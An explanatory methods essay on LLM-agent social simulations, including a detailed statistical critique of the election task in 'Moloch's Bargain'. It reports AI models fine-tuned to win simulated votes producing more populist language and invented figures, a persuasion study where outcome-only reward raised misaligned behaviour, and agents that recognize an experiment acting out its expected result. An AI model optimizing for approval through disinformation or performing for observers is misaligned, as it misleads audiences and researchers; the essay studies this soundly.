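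Whether a persona breaks this rule depends on the research question. In the paper's example, a game about contributing to a shared pot, making most agents highly selfish would be steering in a general study of the game, but not in a study of how selfish people play it. By the same reasoning, giving agents partisan personas is steering if the claim is that competition polarizes AI agents, but acceptable if the claim is about partisans.

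The prompt in a competition arm can state the rule that the experiment is testing, such as "You win if more voters choose you." An instruction like "Attack your opponent without mercy" prescribes how the agent should respond to that rule, so no arm should include it unless the study is about attacks.

Six recent models flagged steering in 50.6% of the prompts. Of the assessable studies of polarization and echo chambers, 46.4% met the requirement. None of the studies of zero-sum and purely competitive games did, but the review included only five. The models agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and they often flagged ordinary personality traits that human experts accepted. The figures are therefore more useful as a warning than as a measure of how many results are wrong.

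Unawareness means agents shouldn't be able to tell what the experiment is about. Models shown the instructions from published studies correctly identified the experiment 65.2% of the time. An agent that recognizes a study of polarization may act out the result it has read about.

A factorial design could show a false interaction if agents recognize the experiment in some cells but not others. A discussion of gun control looks much more like a polarization study when the agents are a Democrat and a Republican competing for votes than when they are two plain assistants. If only the agents with both personas and competition recognize the experiment and play along, their extra extremity will look like a joint effect of the two factors. To check for this, the experimenter can show a fresh copy of the model the full prompt from each cell, ask what the study is testing, and compare the rates of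 correct answers.

A high rate of recognition doesn't prove that it changed the agents' behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a simulation of friendships and enmities whose original prompts listed every relationship. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share of groups that followed a well-known theory of social balance fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes much of the fall to agents no longer recognizing the theory, but the agents also had less information to act on.

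A more direct test is to repeat all four cells with a sentence added to state the hypothesis. If the sentence barely changes the agents' positions in any cell, recognition is unlikely to explain the interaction, unless the agents had already guessed the hypothesis.

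## Checking a published claim: election messages in Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain*, which El and Zou of Stanford released in October 2025, is a prominent source for the claim that competition worsens the political rhetoric of AI models. As Mark Liberman explained that month on the blog *Language Log*, the title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander that uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for races to the bottom. The paper also covers sales pitches and social media posts, but only its election task involves politics.

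### The election task

El and Zou used the biographies of 2,048 real congressional candidates, half for training and half for testing. They gave each biography to one of two small models, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, and asked for a one-paragraph campaign speech. The prompt told the model to "Stay faithful to the biography while making it as compelling as possible."

In training, the model wrote two speeches from each biography. Twenty simulated voters, all running on GPT-4o mini but with different personas, read both speeches, commented on them and voted. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the speech that won the majority, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the speeches that the trained and untrained models wrote for the test candidates.

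Both speeches in each training contest were for the same candidate, although the voters' prompt said that two candidates were running. Because a Republican's speech never competed against a Democrat's, the voters could not fill the training data with winners from one party.

The speechwriting prompt doesn't mention a rival, so competition affects the model only through which speeches are chosen for training. A speech had to beat another to be chosen, so this meets the definition of competition used here. But the design can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of pleasing an audience.

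### The figures behind the headline

| | Untrained | Trained on winning speeches | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populist language, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Votes won against the untrained model, Qwen | – | 52.41% | 53.04% |
| Votes won against the untrained model, Llama | – | 54.16% | 54.87% |

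The 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric in the abstract is the relative increase for Qwen, from 26.69% to 30.01% of speeches. The absolute increase is 3.3 percentage points, or about 34 more speeches out of 1,024. Llama's increase was between 15 and 20 speeches.

The abstract lists the 12.5% rise in populism alongside a 4.9% gain in vote share and a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama trained with text feedback had the 4.9-point vote gain. Qwen trained on winning speeches alone had the rises in populism and disinformation, but it gained only 2.4 points. The vote gain is in percentage points, while the other two figures are relative increases. The abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, where El and Zou presented the paper in 2026, still has the same figures and no absolute rates.

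More than a quarter of Qwen's speeches contained populist language before any training, so training on votes can't have caused those instances. The biographies, the conventions of campaign speeches and the base model could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

It's also unclear how much populist language helped the speeches win. Llama gained more votes than Qwen with a smaller rise in populism. Qwen gained more votes with text feedback than without it, even though its speeches were very slightly less populist with the feedback.

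The populism check is a yes-or-no question about whether a speech uses charged populist language, and its examples include "take back" and "the system is broken." Politicians of either party can use such phrases, even to support moderate policies, so a higher rate doesn't show that the speeches moved left or right. A speech counts as disinformation if it contains numbers that are missing from the prompt, so the check would miss a false claim without a number and flag a true figure that the biography left out.

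These checks are relevant, if crude, for El and Zou's main claim, which is about harmful rhetoric. Citing the paper as evidence of polarization would require another measure, such as blind ratings of where each speech's policies fall on a left–right scale.

### Biographies as implied personas

The prompt asks the model to write a speech and never tells it to be the candidate. But the speeches are in the first person, so the biography works as a persona. The paper's example is the biography of David Kustoff, a congressional candidate from Tennessee. It doesn't name his party, but it says that President Bush appointed him US Attorney, that he will fight regulation, and that "conservative principles" have defined his career. These details clearly imply a party, so the persona is partisan. The prompt also includes his name, and the model may know his party from its training text.

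The biography also says that Kustoff will "fight" for those principles and challenge how Washington works. A speech faithful to the biography could therefore count as populist even if nobody had trained the model to win votes.

The biography does not confound the change that El and Zou report, because the model received biographies both before and after training. But every arm included a political biography, so the result may not extend to models without one.

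The effect of training could still depend on the candidate's biography, as one of the paper's examples suggests. The untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training on winning speeches, it wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", and the model trained with text feedback used the same phrase. Two separately trained models are unlikely to have come up with the same eight words independently, so they probably both took them from the biography. In that case, the model learned to pick out the most combative line in its source, which it could do while staying faithful to that source. A milder biography might not have contained such a line.

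El and Zou don't split their results by party. The candidates are real, so anyone with the speeches could look up each candidate's party and make the split without training another model. If populist language rose mainly in speeches for one party, the cause might be how that party's candidates describe themselves. A similar rise for both parties would make that explanation less likely.

### How certain the increase is

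The paper gives a standard deviation with each result, calculated from three runs of GPT-4o's check. Speeches from the untrained Qwen model scored 26.54%, 26.49% and 27.03%, so the grader is fairly consistent. But these standard deviations don't measure how much the result would change with new candidates, new speeches or another round of training.

A rough calculation can include the variation between speeches. If the 1,024 speeches in each arm are treated as independent, the standard error of Qwen's increase is

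$$\sqrt{\frac{0.267\times0.733}{1024}+\frac{0.300\times0.700}{1024}}\approx0.020,$$

or 2 percentage points. The increase of 3.3 points is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Llama's increases are one standard error or less.

This calculation probably overstates the noise, because the trained and untrained models each write a speech for every test candidate, and pairing the speeches by candidate would reduce it. If the yes-or-no results for the paired speeches have a correlation of about 0.3 or more, Qwen's increase would pass the threshold. El and Zou could check this with their existing data.

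Pairing wouldn't account for differences between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model again could produce a somewhat different result, because the model would write new speeches and the voters would choose different winners. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, although it says one takes 1–2 hours on a single graphics processor. Five runs of the election training for each of the two models would take 10–20 hours in total, plus the time needed to simulate the voters.

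### Voters with personas of their own

The voters' personas come from a collection of character profiles, some of which describe film characters. One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who loves her dog Toto and wants to get back to her aunt and uncle. Another is a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest* who hates his catchphrase. GPT-4o mini is instructed to immerse itself in the character and vote as the character would.

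The voters' personas can therefore affect the result even when the speechwriter has none, because the voters' choices determine which speeches it is trained on. If those personas favour combative language, the speechwriter will learn to produce more of it. Twenty personas on one base model also vary less than twenty people would, because they share that model's preferences.

El and Zou repeated the training with voters described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. They assigned these attributes at random, so the voters weren't representative of the electorate. With these profiles, the average relative increase in populism was 19.3%, compared with 9.8% for the characters. The average increase in election disinformation fell from 25.4% to zero.

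This appears to show that demographic voters reward populism twice as strongly, but the absolute rates suggest otherwise.

| Share of speeches with populist language | Character voters | Demographic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 26.69% | 23.92% |
| Qwen, trained on winning speeches | 30.01% | 29.79% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 29.87% | 29.19% |
| Llama, untrained | 23.02% | 20.87% |
| Llama, trained on winning speeches | 24.45% | 23.86% |
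| Llama, text feedback | 24.97% | 24.38% |

The trained models finished at nearly the same rates with either audience. The increases were larger with demographic voters because the untrained models started lower. The audience can't have caused that lower start, because an untrained model has had no contact with the voters and its prompt doesn't describe them. The lower start probably comes from sampling new speeches, or perhaps from an unreported difference between the two sets of runs.

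The two untrained Qwen rates differ by 2.8 points, almost as much as the 3.3-point increase in the main result. The paper's measure of uncertainty doesn't include this variation, because it is the standard deviation between repeated checks by GPT-4o. The average increase in populism with demographic voters is 17.24 of these standard deviations from no change.

Combining the two sets of results gives a steadier estimate. Qwen's average rate rises from 25.3% to 29.9% after training on winning speeches, an increase of 4.6 points with a standard error of about 1.4. Llama's rises by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. The rate also rises in all eight comparisons between a trained and an untrained model, though these aren't independent, because they share untrained models and probably candidates. I think this is reasonable evidence that the training made Qwen's speeches more populist,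 and weaker evidence that it did the same to Llama's.

The disinformation result looks less reliable. After training on winning speeches, Qwen's rate rose by 1.3 points with character voters (standard error about 1.1) and fell by 0.8 points with demographic voters. The audience may explain the difference, or both changes may be mostly chance. Either way, the abstract's 22.3% doesn't show a general effect of competing for votes.

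### Biographies without a party, or with the other party

To find out how much the political content of the biographies contributes, an experimenter could replace each candidate's name, party, ideology, political allies and policy positions with apolitical material of similar length. As with other neutral personas, the experimenter should check that the editing worked by asking the model to guess each candidate's party.

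Suppose the full biographies give a rate of 27% before training and 30% after it. The stripped biographies might then give any of these hypothetical results:

| Stripped biographies, before training | After training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 30% | The political details make no difference |
| 10% | 13% | The political details raise the starting rate, and training adds 3 points either way |
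| 10% | 10% | Training increases populism only when the biography has political content |

The last row would be an interaction effect, and El and Zou's result would then apply only to models that write as candidates.

The quickest version of this test would give the stripped biographies to the models El and Zou have already trained, to see whether the behavior carries over to apolitical material. A complete version would also train new models on stripped biographies, because the existing ones were trained on partisan speeches.

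The stripped versions still ask for a campaign speech, which may itself elicit clichés. An experimenter could also ask the untrained model to introduce the same people in a community newsletter. If populist language nearly disappeared in the newsletter but not in the speeches, the campaign-speech genre would explain much of the starting rate.

A party-swapped arm would keep each candidate's family and career but exchange the party markers. Kustoff would still be a former prosecutor from Tennessee, for example, but a Democratic president would have appointed him and his principles would be progressive. The experimenter would also have to replace the names, since the model's output might otherwise reflect training data about the real candidate.

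If the populist language moves with the party markers, that would suggest party is the source, and if it stays with the prosecutor who fights corruption, that would suggest it comes from his career. Running the swap before and after training would show whether training increased populism more for one party's candidates than for the other's. Some swapped biographies will look implausible, so the experimenter should also check whether the model ignores the new party or tries to explain it away.

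### Training on speeches chosen at random

El and Zou compare a model trained on winning speeches with an untrained model. The trained model has been fine-tuned, and voters chose the speeches it was trained on. To separate the effects of these two differences, an experimenter could train another copy of the model on one speech from each pair, chosen by a coin toss. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of speeches and the training settings.

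In theory, this random-selection arm should hardly change the model. Let $\pi(m)$ be the probability that the model writes speech $m$. Training on the speech pushes the model in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(m)$. For speeches that the model samples from its own probabilities, the average push is

$$\sum_m\pi(m)\,\nabla\log\pi(m)=\nabla\sum_m\pi(m)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. But this holds only on average and only at the start of training. A sample of 1,024 speeches can pull the model one way by chance, and sampling at a low temperature over-represents its favourite phrases. A random-selection arm measures these side effects.

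If the coin-toss model used populist language in 29% of its speeches, fine-tuning alone would account for about 2.3 of Qwen's 3.3 points, and the voters' choices would account for the remaining 1 point. If its rate stayed near 26.7%, nearly all of the increase would come from the voters' choices. An experimenter could also train a copy on the losing speeches. If voters reward populism, that copy should use populist language less often than the coin-toss model.

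*The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows why this kind of control matters. Researchers fine-tuned models on AI agents' posts from Moltbook, and the models became less truthful. Truthfulness fell to a similar extent in models trained on the same amount of text from Reddit. Without the Reddit comparison, readers could easily have blamed the drop on something specific to the AI agents' posts.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) studied replies to toxic messages. Fine-tuning on the MultiCONAN dataset made the odds of a reply losing its moderating tone 7.3 times as high. Fine-tuning on Reddit text made replies more toxic. Both studies trained models on text from other sources, whereas El and Zou trained each model on its own speeches, so the side effects in their experiment may be smaller.

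El and Zou could also learn something from their existing training data by comparing populist language in the winning and losing speeches. Let $p$ be the share of all training speeches that are populist. If the two speeches in a pair are independent, they differ on this with probability $2p(1-p)$. If voters choose the populist one with probability $w$ when only one is populist, the share of winners that are populist is

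$$p^2+2p(1-p)w.$$

With $p$ at 26.7%, voters would have to choose the populist speech in about 58% of these mixed pairs for the winners to reach 30%. Two speeches from the same biography are probably more alike than this assumes, so there would be fewer mixed pairs and the voters' preference would have to be stronger. If the winning speeches were no more populist than the losing ones, it would be hard to attribute the increase to the voters.

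### Later versions and related results

No one seems to have independently replicated the election task as of October 2026. El and Zou also tested GPT-4o mini, but only on the other two tasks, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election job as unsafe. The election results therefore come from two models with about 8 billion parameters each, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

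The current version of the paper adds a test in which people chose between product descriptions. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This gives some support for using simulated customers in the sales task, but it doesn't show whether American voters would prefer the more populist speeches.

The closest recent result comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which trained models to change a listener's beliefs. When the reward depended only on the outcome, misaligned behaviour rose substantially, apparently because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, honest or not. Combining guidance about strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account improved both behaviour and persuasiveness. The rise in misaligned behaviour supports El and Zou's broader concern about training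 models to win people over. However, the reward depended on how far the listener's beliefs moved, not on beating another speaker, so some of what *Moloch's Bargain* attributes to competition might occur without a competitor.
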